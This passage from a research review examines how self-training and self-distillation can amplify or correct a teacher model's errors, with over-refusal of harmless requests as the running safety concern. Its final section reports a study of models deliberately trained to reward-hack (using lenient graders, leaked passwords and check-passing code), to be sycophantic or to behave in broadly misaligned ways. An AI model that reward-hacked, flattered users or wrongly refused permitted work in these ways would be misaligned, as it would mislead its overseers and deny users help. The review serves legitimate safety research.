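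A confidence threshold of 0.95 removes doubtful labels but keeps a mistake made with 97% confidence. Confirmation bias raises the model's confidence in its wrong predictions, so more of them can pass as training goes on. Wang and colleagues found that FixMatch's accuracy fell quickly when the task grew from 10 to 200 bird species, even though 15% of the images had true labels in every case. For refusals, the same threshold would drop a harmless request that the model refuses 70% of the time and keep one that it always refuses.

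Later methods made the threshold adjustable, which helped less when labels were very scarce. *Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) tested one of these methods, FlexMatch, on a simple task, separating two crescent-shaped groups of points. The pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per group, but clearly less accurate with two. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, the method corrected few of its remaining errors.

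Wen and colleagues then gave the network extra pseudo-labels from a separate clustering method for only five epochs, beginning at the start of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Over 20 repetitions, the extra labels helped more the earlier they were introduced. This is close to the test for entrenchment set out above, but a later correction also has less training time to take effect, so the result alone can't show that the errors had become harder to remove.

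In the methods so far, the network's performance on true labels never directly changes how it makes pseudo-labels. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020) added that connection. After the student takes one training step on the teacher's pseudo-labels, the method measures the student's loss on images with true labels, then adjusts the teacher so that its future pseudo-labels will reduce that loss. In a version of the crescent task with 2,000 points and only six true labels, ordinary pseudo-labelling typically started from a poor classifier and ended up misclassifying half the points, including some of the labelled ones. Meta Pseudo Labels found the right boundary much more often.

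It also reached a then-record 90.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Pham and colleagues used only 10% of ImageNet's labels, accuracy was 73.9%, against 68.1% for the method they had built on. The correction still comes from true labels, so a developer using this approach against over-refusal would need a set of requests for which someone had already decided whether to answer.

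### What happens over repeated rounds

If the student becomes the next teacher, a small push towards certainty can compound. Suppose a developer draws two responses to each request and keeps them only if both refuse or both answer. A model that refuses with probability p produces two refusals with probability p² and two answers with probability (1 − p)². A student that copies the remaining responses perfectly refuses with probability

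p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Each round squares the odds, so a probability above one half approaches 1 and a probability below one half approaches 0. Over three rounds, 0.6 rises to 0.69, 0.84 and then 0.96, while 0.4 falls to 0.31, 0.16 and then 0.04.

Suppose both requests are harmless, so every refusal is a mistake. The average refusal rate is 50% before the first round and 50% after the third, so a test that reports only the average would show no change. But the chance of getting an answer to the first request has fallen from 40% to 4% per try, so retrying now rarely helps.

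Most questions have more than two possible answers, and then a wrong answer can take over from a much smaller share. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed a popular way of training language models on mathematics without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of rewarded responses, then rewards each response that agrees with it. If the most common answer has a share p, the best possible update for that round gives it a share of

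p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. This multiplies the odds of the common answer by e^(1/β). Real training steps go only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 1, provided that the most common answer stays the same and every step makes some progress. As *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had argued in a shorter analysis, this happens whether the answer is right or wrong.

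He et al. checked the prediction by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per step. On one problem, the most common answer's share of responses rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. On the other three, it ended between 98.5% and 99.5%. In a separate test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its own responses. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

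### Gains followed by collapse

With a large set of questions, this kind of training can bring considerable gains before it fails. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model, on its own majority answers. At each training step, the model answered each of 16 problems 32 times. They compared it with the same model trained on correct answers, and tested both on competition problems outside the training set.

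The self-trained model's peak accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy on all three training sets, and on two of them it matched that of the model trained on correct answers. But on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving slowly. The self-assigned reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the full reward because the reward was based on agreement among the model's own answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar case in which a model reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer.

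This collapse differs from confirmation bias as defined above. The theorem from He and colleagues assumes that each problem keeps its original majority answer, so it predicts a model that always gives that answer. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained instead gave the same answer to every problem, including problems it had previously answered correctly. This matters for safety training because a refusal also fits almost any prompt. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself could in principle learn to refuse everything, including requests it used to answer. These experiments covered mathematics and did not test that possibility.

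The size of the training set seems to influence whether training stays stable or collapses. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat et al. suggest that on a small set the model soon agrees with itself on every problem, so the training signal disappears. With a constant supply of new problems, training keeps rewarding agreement, and the easiest way for the model to agree with itself is to give every problem the same answer.

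Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. When He and colleagues varied the main training settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports failures under prolonged training in every model tested except one that specialised in mathematics. That model remained stable when majority answers were the reward, but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. Shafayat and colleagues avoided most of the damage by stopping training near peak performance, which they identified using a few problems with known answers. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also postponed the collapse.

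### Scattered errors and shared errors

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute the early gains despite wrong labels to the combined effect of each batch. All problems share the same weights, so training on one problem also changes the model's responses to the others. In the Qwen3 models they tested, with batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's response to it. The effect of the wrong labels in a batch depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction.

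If wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the effect of the correct labels grows in proportion to it. For labels flipped at random with probability ε, Wilson and colleagues prove that the average update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. With 30% of labels flipped, training is therefore 60% slower but moves in the same direction. But if the errors follow a common rule, their effect grows as fast as that of the correct labels, and a larger batch does not remove it.

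They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by corrupting correct rewards in two ways and comparing the resulting updates with the correct one. They used the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the cosine was about 1. When they flipped the same share according to response length, it fell to 0.29, and at about 31% the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. The model's own majority-vote errors had a similar effect to random ones.

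Over-refusal may be closer to the length-based case. If a model refuses harmless requests because they contain words like "kill" or "attack", many of its errors follow the same rule and would push the weights in a similar direction. A habit of agreeing with the user would have the same effect. This extrapolates from mathematics, but it suggests that a teacher whose 5% over-refusal rate comes mostly from a few trigger words could do more harm than one that makes unrelated mistakes more often.

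Even for scattered errors, the result describes single updates better than long runs. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues' self-trained Qwen3-4B-Base gave the correct majority answer on 77.2% of test problems, up from 74.7%. Training on correct answers instead raised this to 84.5%. Errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

### Frozen and updated teachers

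Freezing the teacher prevents one kind of compounding. In the squaring example, the student's probability approaches 0.69 and stays there however long training lasts, because the targets still come from the original model, with its probability of 0.6. It reaches 0.84 and then 0.96 only if each student becomes the next teacher. Freezing doesn't help with greedy targets, because they push a refusal probability of 0.6 towards 1 in the first round.

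Shafayat and colleagues tested frozen labels by recording the original model's majority answers once and using them throughout training. Training was much more stable than with updated labels, and accuracy was comparable. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate as those from the current model but provided far less of the correct update. The two results are compatible because the first concerns stability over a long run and the second concerns the quality of the learning signal in a short one, and because the models differed.

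Enough training on frozen labels can still ruin a model. He et al. recorded majority answers to 1,024 problems and then made 1,024 updates on them, one problem at a time. The model learned to reproduce the recorded answers perfectly, and its scores on three competition tests fell to zero. The batch size of one may have contributed, because no other problems in the batch could offset a wrong label.

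There are also compromises between freezing the teacher and replacing it at every step. One is to make the teacher a moving average of past students:

θ_T ← ρ θ_T + (1 − ρ) θ_S

where θ_T and θ_S are the weights of the teacher and the student. With ρ at 0.99, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student at each step. This slows the spread of a new error into the targets, but a persistent error still gets there. Another method that Robert and Qader describe keeps the teacher frozen until the student's reward has measurably improved, and only then replaces it. That protects against drift only if the reward tracks correctness. In the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, the self-assigned reward was rising, so such a check would have approved the failing student as the new teacher.

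Robert and Qader find little evidence for choosing among these options when the teacher has privileged information. The only comparison they know of is a side experiment in one paper. In the safety methods described earlier, Fu and colleagues keep the original model as the teacher throughout, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues replace it after every round. Replacing the teacher lets gains in jailbreak resistance build up, but it could also let needless refusals build up on any kind of request that their set of harmless prompts does not cover.

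## When the student corrects the teacher

Training on a teacher's labels can also remove mistakes, making the student more accurate than the teacher even though nobody has corrected the labels. The improvement comes from similarities between inputs. Suppose a model wrongly refuses to explain how to kill a process on a computer, but explains how to stop, end or terminate one. A student that has to treat similar requests alike can't match all four responses, so it matches the most by answering all four requests.

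### The expansion condition

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a theorem about classifiers. We can treat refusal as classification with two classes, the requests a model should answer and those it should refuse.

For each input x, Wei and colleagues define a set B(x) of slightly altered versions of it, such as the same photograph cropped or shifted. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets overlap. The neighbourhood N(V) of a group of inputs V contains the group itself and all its members' neighbours. With Pᵢ(V) for the share of class i that falls in V, the class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if, for every V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a,

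Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{ c · Pᵢ(V), 1 }

In words, every group that makes up no more than a share a of the class must have a neighbourhood at least c times its own size, or one that covers the whole class. The theorem then makes these assumptions:

- The teacher mislabels less than a third of every class. Its error rate in its worst class is ā.
- Every group up to the size ā expands by a factor c̄ greater than 3.
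- Inputs that need different labels are rarely close together. The share of inputs x for which B(x) contains something with a different correct label is at most μ.

The student G learns from the teacher T by minimising

(c+1)/(c−1) · L(G, T) + 2c/(c−1) · R(G) − Err(T)

where L(G, T) is the share of inputs on which student and teacher disagree, and R(G) is the share of inputs x for which the student's label changes somewhere within B(x). The last term, the teacher's error rate, doesn't depend on the student. The number c is the smaller of c̄ and 1/ā. Under these assumptions, the best student satisfies

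Err(G) ≤ 2/(c−1) · Err(T) + 2c/(c−1) · μ

The table shows this upper limit for a teacher that mislabels 10% of each class. In that case c cannot exceed 10.

| Expansion factor c | μ = 0 | μ = 1% | μ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| 6 | 4.0% | 6.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

The theorem requires c to be greater than 3, because at c = 3 the limit would equal the teacher's error even if μ were zero. Wei and colleagues derive an expansion factor of 6 for an idealised case in which each class forms a round cloud of points.

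A numerical example shows why the theorem works. Suppose the teacher wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 harmless requests, c is 6, and the student treats all neighbours alike. If the student keeps 30 of the mistakes, their neighbourhood contains at least 180 requests. The teacher refused at most 100 of these, so it answered at least 80, which the student must also refuse. The student therefore disagrees with the teacher on at least 150 requests, made up of those 80 and the 70 mistakes it corrected. A student that answered all 1,000 requests would disagree on only 100, so correcting every mistake fits the teacher's labels better than keeping 30. The two totals are equal when the student keeps 20 mistakes. A similar argument limits new mistakes to 20, so the student makes at most 40 mistakes in 1,000 requests, which is the 4% in the table.

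The theorem describes a student that has fully minimised this loss over all possible inputs, which real training only approximates. Its assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so a student may still improve on its teacher when they fail.

### A teacher that follows a two-word rule

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a similar theory on a teacher that resembles a model with trigger words. The teacher labelled film reviews as positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. It would therefore mislabel a glowing review that called the film's villain "horrible". The student was a simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a pre-trained model that converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Paraphrases of a review counted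 as its neighbours.

Lang and colleagues use the term pseudolabel correction for cases in which the student is more accurate than the labels it learned from. For a student that fits those labels closely enough, they prove that its error on a class is at most

2α/(1 − 2α) · U + D + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the teacher's error on that class, D is the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher, and U is the share of reviews for which some paraphrase would change the student's label. The number c again measures expansion, but on a scale below 1, and is higher when paraphrase connects correctly and wrongly labelled reviews more closely. With α and D both at 10% and U at zero, the limit is 8% if c is 0.8 and 12.5% if c is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the first case.

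The experiment produced one example of each outcome. The limits in the table come from a tighter version of the formula, and the student's error is the worst of five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Upper limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made slightly more mistakes than the teacher on positive ones. The teacher applied the same rule to both, so knowing that a mistake comes from a trigger word isn't enough to predict whether a student will learn it. That also depends on how many paraphrases of the mislabelled text carry the right label. This is one small experiment, and Lang and colleagues estimated expansion from a sample of review groups because checking every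 possible group is impractical.

The kind of student also matters. A classifier that only counts words could copy the teacher perfectly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight and "horrible" a large negative one. Lang and colleagues conclude that a student corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. This makes correction less likely in self-distillation, because the student already fits all the teacher's mistakes on plain prompts before training begins. It can learn something different from the teacher only in the target context, where it still has something to learn.

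### Averaging out random errors

Another line of theory considers a teacher trained on partly wrong labels. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) studied a two-class problem in which a fraction p of the labels in each class were flipped at random. The student had the same design as the teacher and trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same inputs.

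They prove that for some range of p, the fraction of labels flipped, the student classifies everything correctly while the teacher repeats every flipped label. In one setting, this range includes every p from 37.5% to 46.1%. If 40% of labels are wrong there, the teacher is 60% accurate and the student 100%. The student has no errors to correct if few enough labels are flipped, and it fails along with the teacher if too many are. The proof assumes unlimited data and that all training examples in a class are equally similar to one another, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the examples similar to any mislabelled one.

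The student succeeds because each round of training moves a prediction towards the average for similar examples. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) gives a formula for this. After t rounds, where the first round trains the teacher and the second the student, the prediction for an example is

aᵗ · (its own label) + (bᵗ − aᵗ) · (the average label in its true class) + (1 − bᵗ) · (equal probabilities)

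Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8, and 30% of the labels in one of two classes are wrong. For a mislabelled example, the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 38%. The student gives it 0.16 × 0 + 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 52%, which is enough to correct the mistake. For a correctly labelled example, confidence in the right class drops from 78% in the teacher to about 68% in the student. If 60% of the labels in the class were wrong, the average would favour the wrong class, and further rounds of distillation could not produce a correct majority.

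Das and Sanghavi also trained classifiers on image features from a pre-trained network. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 classes, the student beat the teacher by 2.5 percentage points when 10% of labels were randomly wrong and by 8.5 points when 50% were. With no wrong labels, the student did slightly worse than the teacher on all three image collections in this test.

Errors that followed a pattern did not always reduce the gain. When half the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, were replaced with those of similar classes, such as "ray" for a shark, the student gained 4.2 points, compared with 2.1 for random replacements. But the correct label was still the most common one in each class. About half the sharks were still labelled "shark", and the rest were divided among four other kinds of fish. If nearly every shark had been labelled "ray", there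 would have been nothing to correct the mistake.

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, consider a situation closer to safety training, in which the student sees only the teacher's predictions on new inputs and nobody has the original labels. In their linear models, the student could beat its teacher or do substantially worse. With the right weight, which could be negative, a weighted combination of the two models' predictions almost always beat the teacher. They prove that the teacher's outputs on unlabelled inputs do not contain enough information to choose this weight, but a small set of correctly labelled examples is enough.

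### Scattered and clustered errors

In all of these results, correction depends on whether right answers outnumber wrong ones among the inputs that the student treats as similar. A low overall error rate does not guarantee this. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 requests that form 100 groups of ten similar ones. In 90 of the groups it gets one label wrong, and in the other ten it gets nine wrong. A student that gives every request in a group the group's most common label would produce these errors:

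| | Teacher's errors | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90 groups with one wrong label | 90 of 900 (10%) | 0 of 900 (0%) |
| 10 groups with nine wrong labels | 90 of 100 (90%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| All groups | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Total error falls by 8 points, so a developer who looked only at the total would conclude that training had helped. But in the ten bad groups, error rises by 10 points, leaving no correct answers. This increase counts as amplification under the 5-point margin used earlier.

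The teacher makes 90 mistakes in the good groups and 90 in the bad groups, but the mistakes have different neighbours. In the 90 good groups, each mistake has nine correctly labelled neighbours, so the mistakes expand by a factor of ten. In a bad group, the nine mistakes have a neighbourhood of ten requests, so they expand by a factor of only 1.1. Wei and colleagues note that their theorem can be adapted to test only groups of mistakes like these, but the bad groups would still fail.

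Some recent theory makes a similar distinction. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student can filter out the random part of its teacher's error, but anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits the student's performance. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises other work similarly, saying that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to correct these.

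Language models show something similar on mathematics problems. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compared self-training with training on solutions from an outside teacher, using competition problems that the original model rarely solved. Self-training enabled the model to solve between zero and two of these problems in each run, whereas training on the outside teacher's solutions enabled it to solve eight to eleven. A model that almost never produces a correct solution can learn little from its own outputs.

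### Who benefits from self-training

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measured how unevenly the gains from pseudo-labels are distributed. They trained one classifier on a small labelled set, another on the same set plus pseudo-labelled data, and a third on the full data with all the true labels. For each group of inputs, they calculated a benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with pseudo-labels − accuracy with few labels) / (accuracy with all true labels − accuracy with few labels)

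A ratio of 1 means pseudo-labels were as useful as true ones for that group, and a negative ratio means they lowered its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues use upper bounds on the error to derive the approximation 1 − η/Δ, where η is the rate of wrong pseudo-labels in the group and Δ is the reduction in error expected from more examples. If the extra examples are expected to reduce error by 20 percentage points, a group with 5% wrong pseudo-labels has a ratio of 0.75, and one with 30% wrong has a ratio of −0.5.

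The experiments broadly followed this pattern. In one test on CIFAR-10, the classifier received 20 true labels in each of five classes and 10 in each of the other five. One popular method, MixMatch, lowered accuracy in two of the ten classes, and another, UDA, lowered it in four. Classes that started with higher accuracy generally gained more, though some weak classes also improved, particularly with more labels and better-balanced data.

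They also tested a classifier of toxic online comments, dividing the comments into eight groups by whether each was toxic and which of four racial or ethnic identities it mentioned.

| Training data | Groups made worse | Lowest benefit ratio | Spread between groups (standard deviation, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 true labels, unbalanced | 3 of 8 | −13.8% | 19.3 |
| 400, true labels balanced | 2 of 8 | −11.3% | 17.3 |
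| 400, all data balanced | 1 of 8 | −7.4% | 15.3 |
| 800, all data balanced | 0 of 8 | 3.9% | 7.6 |

In the unbalanced data, the groups whose results worsened included non-toxic comments mentioning Black or Latino people. After Zhu and colleagues balanced all the data, results worsened only for non-toxic comments mentioning white people. The ratio for any single group is probably unreliable, since the affected groups changed between settings and 400 labels is very few for eight groups. The overall trend is more informative and suggests that balanced data and more true labels both reduce the harm.

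### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used the same idea to ask how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let small models stand in for the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, used its predictions to train a much larger one, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, has the same form as the benefit ratio:

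gap recovered = (student's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / (large model's accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy)

If the small model is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin varies widely by task. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer, a task much closer to safety training.

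The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. In many cases, they agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. For example, a student that agrees with a 70%-accurate teacher on 80% of questions must share its wrong answer on at least 10%. Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorise them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. Self-distillation lacks this protection because the student is no larger than its teacher.

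Longer training could make the copying worse. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) later found a similar pattern in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a mathematical analysis of simple image networks. When data was plentiful, the student corrected labels early in training, but overtraining could then undo some of the gain.

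Burns and colleagues also tried an additional loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer mistakes. The loss worked because the large model already had better judgement than its teacher. In safety self-distillation, the student tends to comply with disguised harmful requests in the target context, so rewarding its confidence could strengthen the behaviour that developers want to remove.

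Later theory examined what advantage a student needs. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found a setting in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. They also identified conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations relied on the student having more capacity than the teacher, a different penalty on complexity, or a training run that stopped before the student had absorbed all the teacher's errors. The paper examines whether a student could improve without any of these. In its first example, the student sees too few new inputs to reproduce its teacher exactly, but this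 limitation doesn't apply to a student that starts as a copy of its teacher.

### Which conditions hold for refusals

None of these works tested refusals. Of their assumptions, the limit on the teacher's error is the easiest to meet, because the error rate of a model that refuses 8% of harmless requests is far below one third.

The other two assumptions in the theorem from Wei and colleagues are harder to satisfy together. A trigger-word mistake has correctly answered neighbours only if its neighbourhood includes requests worded without the trigger. But if changing one word is enough to make two requests neighbours, then "How do I kill a process?" is a neighbour of "How do I kill a person?", which needs the opposite response. If the teacher's overall error rate is 8% and c is 6, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when fewer than 2% of requests are that close to one from the other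 class. Defining neighbours as paraphrases, as Lang and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem because a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

Those paraphrases also have to be in the training data with proper answers. Irpan and colleagues' filter keeps only refusals, so the data would contain no similar requests with answers to counteract a wrong refusal. ThinkSafe and the method of Fu and colleagues both include harmless requests, which could help, but only if the student treats some of them as similar to the requests the teacher wrongly refuses. An answered request for a soup recipe probably does little to correct a refusal about killing a process.

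The student must also treat paraphrases consistently. A model that refuses to "kill" a process but agrees to "stop" one is inconsistent on exactly the requests that need correcting. Consistency training for jailbreaks does not address this directly, because it never pairs the "kill" request with the "stop" request. A developer could add pairs of paraphrases, but this would correct the mistake only if the model answered most of them. If it refused most of them, the same training would push it to refuse the rest.

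To find out which case applies, a developer could write about ten paraphrases of each wrongly refused request and count how many the original model refuses. If it refuses only one or two, the error is scattered, and consistency between paraphrases should help remove it. If it refuses nearly all of them, the problem is probably the topic. For example, a model might refuse every question about medication doses, however the user words it.

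Developers need correct answers from outside the model to fix errors of this kind, and it matters which labels they check. In the 100-group example, checking 100 of the 1,000 labels at random would correct an average of 0.9 mistakes in each bad group, leaving about eight of its ten labels wrong. Correcting five wrong labels in each of the ten bad groups would take only 50 corrections and give every group a correct majority.

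## Which misbehaviour grows and which shrinks: tests on models with planted flaws

The theory so far comes mostly from classifiers and mathematics problems, where anyone can check the right answer. To test it on a language model's behaviour, researchers need to know the model's mistakes before consistency training starts. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, therefore trained open models to misbehave in one known way, applied consistency training, and compared how often the models misbehaved before and after. Safety researchers call such a deliberately flawed model a model organism, after the species that biologists study in place of people.

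### The four flaws

Each flaw came from a small set of training examples, and each had its own test:

- Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task intends. The models trained on examples of low-stakes cheating. The test had 24 tasks, which gave them chances to pick a lenient grader, use a leaked password or write code that only passes the listed checks.
- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Here the examples were 3,000 financial questions with subtly reckless advice. The test asked 56 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated each response from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and a rating below 30 counted as misaligned.
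- Sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The models trained on about 20 problems about greatest common divisors, in which users gave correct answers and the model confirmed them. In the test, the users' answers were wrong.
- A spurious correlation is a misleading shortcut. The models learned to rate restaurant reviews from a set in which the positive reviews mentioned "ambiance" and the negative ones did not. The test used 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern.

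Africa and Mani planted each flaw in five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each model, and once in each of two 70-billion-parameter models. That makes 27 models per flaw and 108 in all. They left out runs in which the flaw did not take hold.

### Three phases and seven methods

The first phase planted the flaw in a model. In the second, the flawed model wrote pseudo-labels for prompts it had not trained on (500 in the worked example). In the third, a copy of the flawed model trained on those pseudo-labels as the student, with the original as its teacher.

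Five of the seven methods follow this pattern and differ in how they produce the pseudo-label:

- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding generates three responses with different search procedures, and a separate small model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency requests the answer in three formats and drops the prompt unless the plain answer agrees with at least one of the others.
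- Self-refinement shows the model its own draft and asks for an improved version.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its single response from 0 to 5, then puts the score in front of the response.

These five methods train the student on the same prompts that the teacher answered, so they don't carry behaviour from one context into another. The two that do are bias-augmented consistency training and activation consistency training, the paired-prompt methods described earlier. Of the seven, they are the closest to self-distillation for safety.

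### What happened to each flaw

The size of the changes varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani mainly report how many runs reduced the misbehaviour. If consistency training had no systematic effect, about half the runs should have reduced it. The last column of the table leaves out the paired-prompt methods.

| Planted flaw | Average rate before | Runs that reduced it, all methods | Runs that reduced it, first five methods |
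|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 (63%) | 72 of 135 (53%) |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 (72%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 86 of 173 (50%) | 66 of 133 (50%) |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 (25%) | 34 of 134 (25%) |

The paper's text gives a total of 602 runs, but these rows add up to 682. That total appears to include only 80 runs for the two paired-prompt methods together, while the detailed results list 80 for each.

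Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually shrank, sycophancy usually did not, and spurious correlations shrank in some cases and grew in others. But without the paired-prompt methods, reward hacking shrank only about half the time.

The next table gives the average change in percentage points for the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The paper also gives averages that include the 70-billion-parameter models. For diverse decoding on reward hacking, for example, the average is −21.5 with those models and −27.7 without them.

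| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Bias-augmented consistency training | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
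| Activation consistency training | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani define amplification and suppression as changes of more than 5 points. Only 5 of the 20 averages for the first five methods changed that much. These were decreases in reward hacking under two methods and in emergent misalignment under one, and increases in sycophancy under two.

The paired-prompt methods had much larger effects, but they may also have damaged the models. Models trained with them scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is hardly better than guessing. Models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. Africa and Mani describe this as a trade of capability for safety, but a model that can no longer answer questions may also be unable to carry out a reward hack. In that case, the 55-point drop would be weak evidence about its inclinations.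 The sycophancy test has a related weakness, because the judge had to label every response as agreement or correction, even an incoherent one. The MMLU scores are also uncertain, because the results broken down by model instead of by method average about 33%, not 52%, for the same number of runs.

### Picking the highest-scoring answer

Several of these methods, and much of ordinary post-training, generate several answers and keep the best. Africa and Mani prove a proposition about when this increases misbehaviour. Draw k independent answers to a prompt, give each a score S, and keep the answer with the highest score, Y*. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. Then

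P(Y* is misaligned) = E[ η(highest of the k scores) ]

Drawing more answers raises the highest score, so if η never falls as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and this probability never falls as k grows. If η never rises with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers misbehave and 40% of the low-scoring ones do. A random answer then misbehaves 50% of the time. If we sample three answers and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one has a high score is 7/8, so the selected answer misbehaves with probability 7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.4, or 57.5%. Sampling more answers brings this closer to 60% but never above it, because selection can't make the training data worse than the highest-scoring answers.

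A developer can use this as a test before training. They sample many answers from the teacher, score them, have a judge mark the bad ones, and sort the answers into ten groups by score. If the share of bad answers rises with the score, the developer should choose a different score. To test for over-refusal, the developer would use harmless requests as prompts and count refusals as bad answers. This might expose a problem with self-confidence as a score, since refusals often consist of stock phrases that a model gives high probability.

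The test covers only the effect of choosing among answers, so it can't predict what the student will learn from them. The proof doesn't strictly apply to diverse decoding, because the three answers there come from different procedures rather than independent draws.

### Why selection is probably not the main cause

Africa and Mani applied this test to their own models and found mostly flat curves. In the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, for example, the rate of reward hacking ranged from 47% to 56% across the ten score groups for diverse decoding. According to the proposition, selection could have moved the rate by only a few points.

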